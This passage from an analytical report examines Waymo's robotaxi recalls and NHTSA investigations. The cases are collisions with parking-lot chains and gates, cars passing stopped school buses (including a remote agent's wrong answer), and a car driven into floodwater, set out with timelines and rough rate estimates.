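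In its second letter, on June 11, NHTSA requested much more information, including every similar incident from July 2021 through June 2024. "Similar" covered any contact with a stationary object that could reasonably damage property, any wrong response to a traffic control device (or to something the software mistook for one), any driving that probably broke a traffic law, and any unauthorized driving on private property. The agency also asked for Waymo's mileage by month and area, with and without a human supervisor in the car, which would have let it calculate how often the incidents happened. The answers were due on August 6.

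NHTSA also specified that gates and chains count as traffic control devices when they control traffic on private property that the cars can enter. So a car that drives into a chain across a parking lot entrance makes two mistakes, hitting an object and trying to use a closed entrance.

### Sixteen collisions

In the recall report, Waymo wrote that NHTSA had cited seven collisions with chains or gates, the first on December 4, 2022 and the last on April 25, 2024. Waymo told the agency about nine more, dated from February 28 to December 11, 2024. Nobody was injured in any of the 16.

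The chain collisions happened at walking pace, mostly in parking lots. In March 2023, a car leaving a San Francisco parking lot ran into a chain between a road sign and a temporary pole, and the tension pulled the sign down (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 30270-5318*). In November 2023, a car in Tempe, Arizona, touched a chain separating two sections of a lot at 2 miles an hour (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 30270-6838*, which reproduces Waymo's filing). Late one evening in April 2024, a car in Santa Monica touched a chain at 4 miles an hour (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 30270-7729*). In May 2024, the month the investigation opened, a car turning left into a lot at Arizona State University hit the chain across its entrance (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 30270-7936*, 2024).

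At 4 miles an hour, a car that brakes moderately stops in less than two feet, so these cars had time to stop even if they recognized the chain very late. Either the software never registered the chain as an obstacle, or it registered the chain and drove on.

The gate collisions were different because the gates were moving. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7058* describes a car entering an apartment complex in Scottsdale, Arizona, in January 2024 while an automatic gate was closing. The gate hit the car's rear corner as it drove through at 10 miles an hour. At that speed a car covers roughly its own length every second, so it would have cleared the gate a fraction of a second later. The next month, a car in Los Angeles approached a gate that had started to close and scraped its right side against the gate at 8 miles an hour, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7308*.

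### Two kinds of fault

In its definition of the defect, Waymo said the collisions happened "due to the manner in which the object was detected" or because of how the software responded to the detection. It didn't say how many of the 16 collisions had each cause.

Some of the crash reports allow a guess at what went wrong. In August 2024 a car in Scottsdale began to pass a metal gate as the gate was closing. It slowed to 1 mile an hour and steered left, but the gate still touched its front right sensor (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8357*). The car had clearly detected the gate, so the fault lay in its response. Slowing down is sensible when an obstacle is still, but here it kept the car within reach of a moving gate. Waiting outside would have been better. In another Scottsdale collision that month, a gate was open as the car approached, then began to close and touched both passenger-side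 doors (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8602*). The software may have detected this gate correctly but failed to predict that it would move.

A crash in Los Angeles in December 2024 came from a different kind of error. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a lowered gate arm, which then rose to let another vehicle through. The Waymo car tried to follow, and the arm came down on its front, according to a filing reproduced by Platform Aeronaut. A human driver would usually know that such an arm opens for one vehicle at a time. The software could detect the arm's position at every moment and still make this mistake.

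The chains are harder to explain, and Waymo hasn't said why its software had trouble with them. One likely reason is that the map is little help. Waymo could draw a line on the map beside a utility pole because the pole doesn't move, but someone may hang a chain across an entrance at closing time and take it down in the morning. NHTSA evidently had this in mind when it asked how Waymo limits the effect of traffic control devices that people move after the company has mapped an area. The car has to detect a chain with its sensors alone, and a chain is thin, with ordinary pavement underneath and behind it.

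Classification could also fail. If the cars used something like the method in Waymo's 2016 patent application, a height check should rule out driving over a utility pole, but a sagging chain might be low enough to pass. A trained classifier would then have to decide whether the car could drive over the chain.

### From the first collision to the recall

| Date | Event | Days since the first collision NHTSA cited |
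|---|---|---|
| December 4, 2022 | First of the seven collisions cited by NHTSA | 0 |
| April 25, 2024 | Last of the seven | 508 |
| May 13, 2024 | NHTSA opens its investigation | 526 |
| November 7, 2024 | Repaired software starts to reach the cars | 704 |
| December 11, 2024 | Last of the nine further collisions | 738 |
| December 26, 2024 | Last car updated | 753 |
| May 1, 2025 | Safety Board decides to recall | 879 |
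| May 12, 2025 | Waymo files the recall report | 890 |
| July 25, 2025 | NHTSA closes its investigation | 964 |

This was far slower than the first two recalls, in which new software began to reach the cars nine and eight days after the collisions. Waymo wrote that it had already identified chains, gates and similar barriers as "an area for improvement" through its internal safety processes, and that software updates were in progress when NHTSA began its investigation. It evidently treated the problem as routine development work, which is understandable given the low speeds and minor damage. Chains and gates also vary more than a single type of pole, so the repair may have needed more time.

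Waymo described the November release as the culmination of a series of improvements, so some cars may have become safer before then. Waymo gave no dates for the earlier improvements and reported no interim restrictions, such as keeping cars out of gated lots.

The release took 49 days to reach the whole fleet, compared with 23 days for the towed-truck repair and six for the utility pole software. One of the collisions happened during those 49 days, and Waymo didn't say whether that car already had the new software.

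Waymo filed seven working days after the Safety Board's decision, although the federal rule allows five. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the filing, *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), gives the same filing date, May 12, and does not mention the delay.

### The closure

By the end of the investigation, NHTSA had counted 367 incidents, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury. Both *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, an article on the consumer site CarComplaints, and Asianet Newsable (2025) reported these totals. The count rose from 22 mostly because the June 2024 letter defined incidents broadly, not because the driving suddenly got worse, and about 70 percent of the incidents involved no crash.

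According to The Star, the agency said it closed the case because of its own analysis of the data and the recalls for the utility pole and for barriers. Waymo said it was pleased with the outcome.

But the two recalls were based on only 17 collisions, one with the pole and 16 with chains or gates, so at least 92 of the 109 crashes NHTSA had counted fell outside them. The one injury did too, because Waymo reported none in either recall. Neither recall addressed collisions with parked vehicles, driving in opposing lanes or entering construction zones, all of which were in the agency's opening notice. Waymo may have dealt with these in ordinary software updates, or NHTSA may have found them too rare to pursue. The press accounts of the closure don't make clear which. A recall in June 2026 did address construction zones, so closing that part of the case looks premature in hindsight.

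The law firm Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025) told clients that the agency had closed the case "finding no systemic safety violations", which goes further than the news reports support. Closing a case because the company has recalled the product does not mean the agency found no defect. The firm also described the probe as covering 22 incidents with no injuries, which was true only at the start.

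NHTSA's investigation of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, shows how the agency reasons when it closes a case of this kind. Zoox's cars sometimes braked hard for no good reason, and NHTSA began looking into them three days before it opened the Waymo case. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports that the agency studied the hard-braking events in Zoox's data and concluded that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox had updated all its cars by November 7, 2024, the day Waymo's repair began to go out, and it filed a recall the following March. NHTSA closed the case at the end of that month, citing the recall and Zoox data showing that the hard-braking incidents had been resolved.

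### Collisions after the repair

Waymo cars kept hitting barriers after the repair. In April 2025, more than three months after the last car received the new software, cars hit chains across parking lot entrances in Phoenix and Tempe, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11297* and *Report 30270-10631*. In the same month, a gate arm came down on a Waymo car in Atlanta as it followed another vehicle through (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10561*). A similar collision had happened in Los Angeles the previous December.

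Another car hit a hanging chain in Tempe in May (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10891*). Two more cars hit chains in Los Angeles in June (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11193* and *Report 30270-11239*). In July a car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm and then drove forward into it (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11467*). In September a car in Austin hit a chain at 8 miles an hour, the fastest of these collisions (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11805*).

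That makes at least eight collisions in six months. None of the reports mentions an injury. Waymo had claimed only that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, and a rough calculation supports that. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported at the time of the recall that Waymo's safety statistics covered 50 million miles. If the 16 earlier collisions happened over about that distance, the rate was one per three million miles. NHTSA later put Waymo's total at 100 million miles in July 2025 and its pace at two million a week, so by the end of September the cars had driven roughly 70 million miles beyond the first 50 million. Eight collisions over that distance is one per nine million miles, about a third of the earlier rate.

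The true improvement could be smaller, because the eight collisions are only those in public crash reports, and many contacts with a chain may fall below the $1,000 reporting threshold in force since mid-June 2025. But the earlier count of 16 could also be incomplete, which would raise the estimated improvement.

Waymo mentioned none of these collisions in its recall report, though at least three of them came before the Safety Board's decision on May 1. The dates it gave stop at December 11, 2024. A reader of NHTSA's acknowledgement letter learns that Waymo had repaired every affected car by December 26, and would reasonably conclude that the problem was over. At least six of the eight collisions also came before NHTSA closed the case in July, and the agency should have had reports of most of them by then. NHTSA may have accepted a lower rate of collisions. If so, it should have said so,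 because people who run parking lots and gated communities would want to know that the cars still sometimes hit their barriers.

The gate arm error was still occurring in June 2026. In Scottsdale, gate arms lifted for an SUV, a Waymo car followed it, and the arms came down on the Waymo, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15671*. The same sequence had occurred in Los Angeles 18 months earlier, so the repair probably never covered it.

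### What the regulator added

By Waymo's account, NHTSA contributed little beyond reporting requirements. The company already knew about the problem and was working on it, and it had repaired every car four months before it decided to recall. It wrote that it filed the recall "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations".

The other possibility is that the investigation changed what Waymo did, but there is little sign of this. The first collision NHTSA cited was 17 months old when the agency opened its case, and the main repair went out within six months of the opening. An engineering team with a long list of minor faults might well move one up when a federal agency starts asking about it. But Waymo can repair a fault in days when it considers the matter urgent, as it did with the utility pole a week after the investigation began, and it didn't do that for chains and gates.

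The nine additional collisions are weaker evidence of the regulator's influence than they look, because Waymo had to report crashes under the Standing General Order anyway. For example, it filed the May 2024 collision at Arizona State University as an ordinary monthly report. The investigation did give NHTSA a right to the video and the software's planned path, which the crash reports don't contain and the public hasn't seen.

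The investigation very probably led to the recall. Waymo wrote that it had "ongoing discussions with NHTSA regarding the evaluation of comparative risk", meaning how the cars' risk compares with that of human drivers. It probably argued that its cars were safer overall and that light contacts with chains didn't amount to a safety defect. Four months passed between the last repair and the decision to recall, almost exactly as long as in the Zoox case, which suggests that both filings followed the agency's timetable more than the engineers'. An email from the later school bus inquiry shows directly how the defects office treats such repairs. The office's director, Tanya Topka, who had also approved opening the 2024 case, asked Waymo whether it had a software fix and, if so, "does Waymo plan to file a recall for the fix?"

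The recall's main benefit was public disclosure. Before May 2025, anyone interested in these collisions had to find them among hundreds of crash reports with the street names blacked out. The recall report tied 16 of the collisions to one defect and gave the date of the repair. The report would have been much more useful if Waymo had explained the cause.

Only Waymo and NHTSA have the records that would show whether the investigation also sped up the repair. The most useful would be the dated list of software changes that NHTSA requested in June 2024. The list was also to include any changes Waymo might introduce in the next 120 days, a period that covered the November release if Waymo answered by the August deadline. A list that included work on chains and gates from 2023, with a release already planned for late 2024, would support Waymo's account. If the work began only after May 13, or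 if Waymo brought the planned release forward around then, the agency deserves some of the credit. The monthly mileage and incident counts that NHTSA requested would also help, because a collision rate that was falling before May 2024 would show that the improvements were already under way.

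## Stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo's fourth recall, number 25E084, covered 3,067 cars that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo had updated every car by the time it filed on December 10, 2025. But its cars kept passing stopped school buses, which led to NHTSA's recall query of November 2026.

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the driver's side. Some buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar at the front bumper that makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them.

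### How an update broke a working behavior

Waymo's cars have a feature meant to keep them from blocking what the company calls priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. If a city bus is trying to pull out and a Waymo car is in its way, the car should move. By Waymo's account, this feature caused no trouble around stopped school buses until a software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, an encounter could go wrong in four steps:

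1. The car slows or stops for a school bus with its lights flashing.
2. Using the new prediction method, the software concludes that the car may be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The software decides that the car should move out of the way.
4. The car drives on, although the bus still has its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo hasn't published the details of the second step, but an example with invented numbers shows how an old rule can start to give wrong results. Suppose the prediction stage estimates the probability that a bus needs the space where the car is stopped, and the car moves if that probability is above 0.5. For a school bus with its stop arm out, the old method gives 0.1, so the car stays, while the new method gives 0.6, so the car moves.

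The new method could still be better on average. Suppose a test contains 1,000 encounters with priority vehicles, 20 of them with stopped school buses. The old method gets 900 right, including all 20 school buses. The new one gets 950 right but fails on every school bus. An engineer who looked only at the totals would approve the update. To catch this regression, someone has to score the school buses separately.

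Waymo hasn't said how it tested the release. It may have missed the fault because most schools are closed in the weeks before August 20, so test cars would have met few school buses. That is only a partial excuse, because Waymo could have run the new software on recordings of school buses from earlier terms.

Waymo wrote that with the new software, a car no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo didn't mention any change to the prediction method. The repair is sensible because the car should stay stopped even when its forecast about the bus is wrong, but it works only if the software detects the flashing lights or extended arm.

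### Two accounts of September 22

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on October 17, 2025, because of a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta on September 22. According to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing the crossing control arm and the stop arm while students were getting off. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta* reports that a woman filmed the incident.

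This was the only incident in NHTSA's file at that point. The agency reasoned that Waymo's cars had very probably done the same thing before, given how much the fleet drove.

Waymo also dated its first known event to September 22, but described it differently. In its recall report, Waymo wrote that a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo said it found the event through "field monitoring" and received no citation for it. It didn't name the city.

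These are more likely than not the same event, since they share a date. The descriptions fit poorly, though, since the car stopped in one and only slowed in the other, and Waymo didn't mention a video. Waymo may have found the event in its own data before the video became news, in which case both accounts of the discovery could be true. If there were two events on the same day, the recall report leaves out the one that started the federal investigation.

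According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus in Atlanta was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible. Failing to detect the signals is a different problem from detecting them and determining that the car is in the way. So either the Atlanta car had a fault that the recall didn't address, or Waymo's first explanation was wrong.

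### From the first event to the recall

| Date (2025) | Event | Days since the first known event |
|---|---|---|
| August 20 | Date of the software release with the new prediction method; most cars get it in mid-September | |
| September 22 | First known event | 0 |
| September 25 | First of 12 citations that Waymo tied to the fault | 3 |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens its investigation | 25 |
| October 30 | Field Safety Committee orders a hotfix | 38 |
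| November 5 | Hotfix starts to reach the cars | 44 |
| November 14 | Last of the 12 citations | 53 |
| November 17 | Last car updated | 56 |
| December 2 | Safety Board decides to recall | 71 |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report | 79 |

Waymo had the repair on its first cars six days after the committee ordered it. Most of the delay came before Waymo understood that it had a fault. Its monitoring detected the September 22 event, but its engineers identified the behavior only in October, while analyzing why the cars were passing more school buses. There had been no crashes, so there were no crash reports of the kind that reveal other failures.

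It is unclear whether the investigation prompted that analysis. Waymo didn't say on which day in October its engineers found the fault, and it left NHTSA's investigation out of its chronology. The committee ordered the hotfix 13 days after NHTSA opened the investigation, but the engineers could have found the fault before or after it opened.

Waymo reported no interim measure, so the hotfix was the first protective step. Waymo also filed the recall report late, six working days after the board's decision, when the rule allows five. Its recall report on gates and chains had been late too.

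Waymo played down the risk in the recall report, noting that no collision had occurred and that the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians worked normally while a car drove past a bus. That is reassuring if the car is moving very slowly. At 5 miles an hour, a car that brakes moderately stops in under three feet. At 25 miles an hour it needs about 67 feet, or about 27 feet with very hard braking. A child who steps out from in front of a bus may be much closer than that, and no sensor on the car can detect a child through the bus. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* described several videos in which cars kept accelerating past buses while students got on and off.

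### What Austin's cameras recorded

The best public evidence comes from the Austin, Texas, school district, whose buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. On November 20, 2025, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed 19 buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Austin ISD (2025) wrote that one car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

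Five of the 19 violations came after November 5, when Waymo wrote to the district about software updates. The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". They were right about the speed, but the five incidents are weak evidence that the updates didn't work. Waymo began the rollout on November 5 and finished it on November 17, and the latest of the 19 violations happened on November 14, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The incidents do show that Waymo reassured the district too early, or at least too vaguely.

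The district demanded that Waymo stop operating its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, and asked for an answer that day. Four days later, NHTSA's Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to.

Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its fixes were sufficient and its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Axios reported no figures to support the comparison.

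This position was defensible on November 20, because the demand covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and Waymo had updated its last car three days before. It became much harder to defend within two weeks. On December 1 another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin. According to a complaint quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, the bus had already been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. The Safety Board met the next day and decided to recall. Waymo didn't mention the incident in the recall report it filed nine days after it happened.

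By mid-January the count was 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The district again asked Waymo to stop driving at bus times. At a Senate hearing soon afterwards, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was evaluating each incident and had already put some fixes into its software. The Verge noted that Waymo did not commit to stop operating around school buses in the meantime. Waymo could also have set a narrower limit by keeping its cars off the streets around bus stops when buses were using them, just as in 2026 it kept them off fast roads that were likely to flood.

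Fines put little pressure on Waymo. Austin's tickets cost $300 each, and the city mails them to Waymo as the cars' registered owner. Atlanta police had issued Waymo six notices by December 2025, each with a $1,000 fine (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). Hafezizadeh, an Austin school official, told School Transportation News that fewer drivers were repeat offenders than before. A person who gets a ticket can decide to be more careful the next day, but Waymo's cars behave the same way until the company changes the software.

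### Violations with other causes

Several pieces of evidence suggest that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses for more than one reason, and that the recall dealt with only one of them.

Austin recorded 19 violations by November 14, but Waymo tied only 12 citations, from all cities, to the fault in the recall. That leaves at least seven Austin violations that Waymo did not tie to the fault. Some may never have led to a citation, and Waymo may have been strict about which ones it attributed to the fault, but some probably had another cause.

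The dates also suggest that some violations happened before the faulty software release. Spotlight South Cobb News' *NHTSA Investigating Waymo After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that Atlanta's schools documented six violations between May and December. Any violation in May would have come three months before the release. The Austin videos in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* begin on August 19, the first day of school and about four weeks before most cars had the new software, though that may be only the day the district's search of its recordings began. Waymo wrote that its engineers had been studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses, which implies that the rate wasn't zero before.

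The recall also defines the fault narrowly, as slowing or stopping for the bus and then setting off too soon. Hafezizadeh said that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, which fits that definition, but also that some didn't stop at all, a failure the definition doesn't cover.

A possible second cause is trouble recognizing the signals. Peña told the senators that Waymo was working with the Austin district to collect data on different lighting patterns and conditions, and Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses in December, after the repair. Waymo would probably not need such data to fix a rule about blocking buses. Wendy Ju, a Cornell Tech professor who studies how people interact with robots, told The Verge that engineers struggle to design for situations they haven't foreseen. That explains a pickup towed at an angle well, but it is a poor explanation for school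 buses, which are large and yellow and have carried flashing lights for decades.

There were too few violations after the repair to show how much it helped. Austin's count rose by five, from 19 to 24, in the eight weeks after November 17, about five of which were school weeks. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, there would have been seven or eight more violations. If the hotfix had prevented cases like the 12 cited but not those like the other seven of the 19, there would have been about three. Chance could explain the difference between five and either number.

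The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses, although Waymo has many cars in the city. The cars may have performed better there, or the district may have had fewer ways of detecting violations.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The clearest case with a different cause happened in Austin on January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the last car received the hotfix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but can't order a recall, reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

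Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on a street with two lanes in each direction to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

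The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the passing cars prompted the Waymo car's question. The NTSB gave only the order of events, so the question may instead have come from the software's uncertainty about the lights.

The agent made the mistake, but the system's design allowed one wrong answer from a person more than a thousand miles away to undo the software's safe stop. Waymo's hotfix didn't prevent this because it keeps a car stopped only when the software has identified the bus's signals as active. Here the software had not, and it relied on the agent.

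Waymo could make this safer by requiring a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, or by having the car wait until the bus leaves. Either change would sometimes hold up traffic behind a parked bus with its lights off, but that is a minor drawback. The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent answered "No". Possible reasons include a poor camera view, a delay in the video and haste, and each would need a different fix.

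NHTSA had asked about this weakness before the incident. In a letter dated December 3, 2025, it told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, the criteria for letting a car proceed, and how the company designs changes to the remote staff's interface (NHTSA, 2025). The answers were due on January 20, eight days after the Austin car drove past the bus.

Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, five of them driven by people. This supports Waymo's point that humans often break this law. But the Waymo car had already stopped when the first of the six went by, so it only had to stay where it was to obey it.

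The NTSB is examining another violation in Austin, on January 14, involving a bus on a special-needs route. It later added one from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman wrote that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem. He expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

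### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened the recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 cars with the 5th generation ADS, and closed its earlier investigation in favor of it. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency wants to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it.

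The agency's main reason is that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The update may still have helped, because the cars drove with the faulty software for only about nine weeks before that day, and nearly a year passed between that day and the query. If the cars had passed 20 buses in those nine weeks and 25 in the 35 or so school weeks that followed, most incidents would have come after the update, even though the weekly rate had fallen by about two thirds. The fleet also grew in that time, so the rate per car would have fallen further.

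NHTSA hasn't published how many school bus incidents it counted. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency marked the total as confidential, along with the number that came from Waymo, and listed only eight traffic citations from Austin. The public record contains far more violations before November 17 than after it. Since most of NHTSA's incidents fall after that date, the agency very probably has later cases that never became public. These most likely came from Waymo's own files, which NHTSA had requested in its December 2025 letter, using a broad definition of the violations.

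Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure, since the first known incident brought none. The period also included the summer holidays, when there were fewer school days. But at the earlier rate, the Austin district would have recorded about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. If the district was still checking its cameras as before, a drop to zero is far too large to be due to chance.

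The end of the citations is good news, but it doesn't show whether the recall remedy worked. Waymo's cars were still passing stopped buses in December, January and March with the hotfix installed, so whatever ended the citations probably came later, perhaps better recognition of the lights, new instructions for remote staff, or another change to the planning rules. The hotfix may have fully corrected the fault in the recall report and left the others in place, or it may have corrected that fault only in part.

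In the December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked which software version each car was running at the time of the incident, whether remote staff were involved, and what explained the decisions that led to the violation. It also asked how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which would give the rate of violations per encounter. With the same information for 2026, the agency could sort the later incidents by cause.

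Under the reasoning NHTSA applied to Tesla in 2021, Waymo may have had to file another recall report if a later update corrected a separate safety defect. Waymo has filed none about school buses since December 2025. TechCrunch reported that the query could lead to a demand for a new or expanded recall.

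## Flooded roads and police hand signals, 2026

Two of Waymo's 2026 recalls each stemmed from a single event. In April, an empty car drove into floodwater that it had detected. In the other case, a car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo limited where and when its cars could drive to address the flooding problem, but changed the software to address the hand-signal problem.

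### Slowing for water without stopping

On April 20, 2026, a Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo said the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it away, according to *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* (Karlis, 2026). The car was empty and nobody was hurt.

Waymo said the defect was that, on higher-speed roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The fault was therefore in planning, because the software had the right information about the road but responded with the wrong action.

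Slowing down is sensible for a puddle, because tires can lose their grip on a film of water at speed, and it gives the sensors more time to examine the road. But it doesn't help in deep water, which will float a car at any speed. If a car weighs 5,000 pounds and has an underside of 90 square feet, each inch of water above the underside pushes up with about 470 pounds of force. The car floats once the water is about 11 inches above its underside, assuming none gets in. A current can push the car off the road before it floats, because the tires grip less as the water supports more of its weight.

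The surface of muddy water shows little about its depth, so the car has to respond without a reliable measure of it. The arithmetic is the same as for the utility pole. Suppose that the harm from stopping is 1, counting the delay and the small chance that a car behind runs into it, and that the harm from driving slowly into impassable water is 200. The car should then stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds 1 in 200. The chance will nearly always be above that threshold for water that the software has already classed as possibly impassable. The car should therefore slow to a stop unless a closer look shows that the road is passable.

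Waymo didn't explain why the fault is confined to faster roads. Perhaps the planning software gave more weight there to the danger of being hit from behind, and slowed the car as a compromise instead of stopping it. The car may instead have detected the water late. At 40 miles an hour, a car needs about 170 feet to stop with moderate braking, so if it recognized the water at 100 feet, it would reach the edge at 26 miles an hour. That is a weaker explanation, because very hard braking would stop the car in about 70 feet, and "proceeded" sounds more like a choice to drive on than a failed attempt to stop.

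### What Waymo gained by restricting the cars

Waymo restricted its cars the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 of them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

The interim remedy did not change how the software responded to water, so a car that met a flood outside the restricted times and places could do the same thing again. Electrek's (2026) description of the recall as an over-the-air software update, similar to a smartphone patch, is therefore misleading.

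The main advantage of a restriction is speed. Waymo protected its whole fleet within a day, whereas the software fix for the utility pole reached the last car 13 days after the crash. Like the map repair for the pole, a restriction also adds no new driving behavior, so it carries little risk of a regression. A rerouted car can still get into trouble, but on a road it already drives. Waymo also didn't need to know why the car had driven into the water, only where and when cars were likely to encounter more flooding.

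### What the restriction cost

One result was lost rides, because Waymo suspended its San Antonio service after the flood. Electrek reported in May that Waymo would probably resume it within days, but passengers had to wait until mid-September. The San Antonio fleet was only a few dozen cars, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Waymo said in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) that it was providing more than half a million rides a week, which is about 130 per car. At that rate, 30 cars idle for 21 weeks would miss about 80,000 rides. The real number is probably lower, because the service had opened only in late February.

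The other drawback is that the protection depends on the accuracy of the forecasts and maps behind it. Waymo (2022) noted in a post about its own weather map that weather stations are typically at airports and may not reflect conditions even a short distance away, such as between San Francisco's airport and the city's Sunset district. Flooding is more local still, since one blocked drain can fill an underpass while the next street stays dry.

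Waymo already limited its service in bad weather before the recall. On Christmas Day 2025 it paused its Bay Area service because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Waymo described the April restrictions as "additional" in its recall report. Any limits that applied in San Antonio on April 20 did not keep the car off the flooded road.

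### Stranded again in Atlanta and San Francisco

On May 20, a month after Waymo applied the tighter limits, an empty car still got stranded in Atlanta after heavy rain. Waymo paused its Atlanta service the next day, and also stopped in Dallas and Houston because of forecast storms, according to Quartz (2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported pauses in five cities in total.

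San Francisco flooded on November 18. The water was up to three feet deep in places, according to a local report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), but one car blocked traffic at a flooded intersection on Oak Street and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m.

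These incidents are mixed evidence about the original fault. Campbell (2026) wrote in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't navigate the flooded streets. A car that stops at the edge of deep water is doing what the San Antonio car should have done, even if it holds up traffic. A disabled car is more worrying because it may have driven into the water. It is also unclear whether the recall covers these streets, because Waymo limited the defect to "higher speed roadways" without giving a threshold, and its only example is the 40 mph road in San Antonio.

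Five days later, Waymo paused its entire Bay Area service rather than rely on the cars' judgment. The pause began at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the next storm arrived, because of forecasts of heavy rain and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials were asking people to avoid nonessential travel that week, so the pause was less disruptive than it would have been in a normal week. Stopping all service was reasonable after November 18, but it was a much blunter measure than keeping cars off certain roads, which suggests that Waymo didn't trust the narrower measure in a severe storm.

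### No published final remedy

NHTSA required more than a restriction. In its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency noted that Waymo had supplied no final remedy and required an amended report describing one. Waymo said at the time that it was working on "additional software safeguards".

The final remedy was still under development on June 20, according to a copy of the agency's data in AutoSoftToday's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The same record lists a completion rate of 0 percent, although every car had received the interim remedy two months earlier. The June recall on freeway construction zones also began with a restriction, but by early July Waymo had included a software remedy in an amended report.

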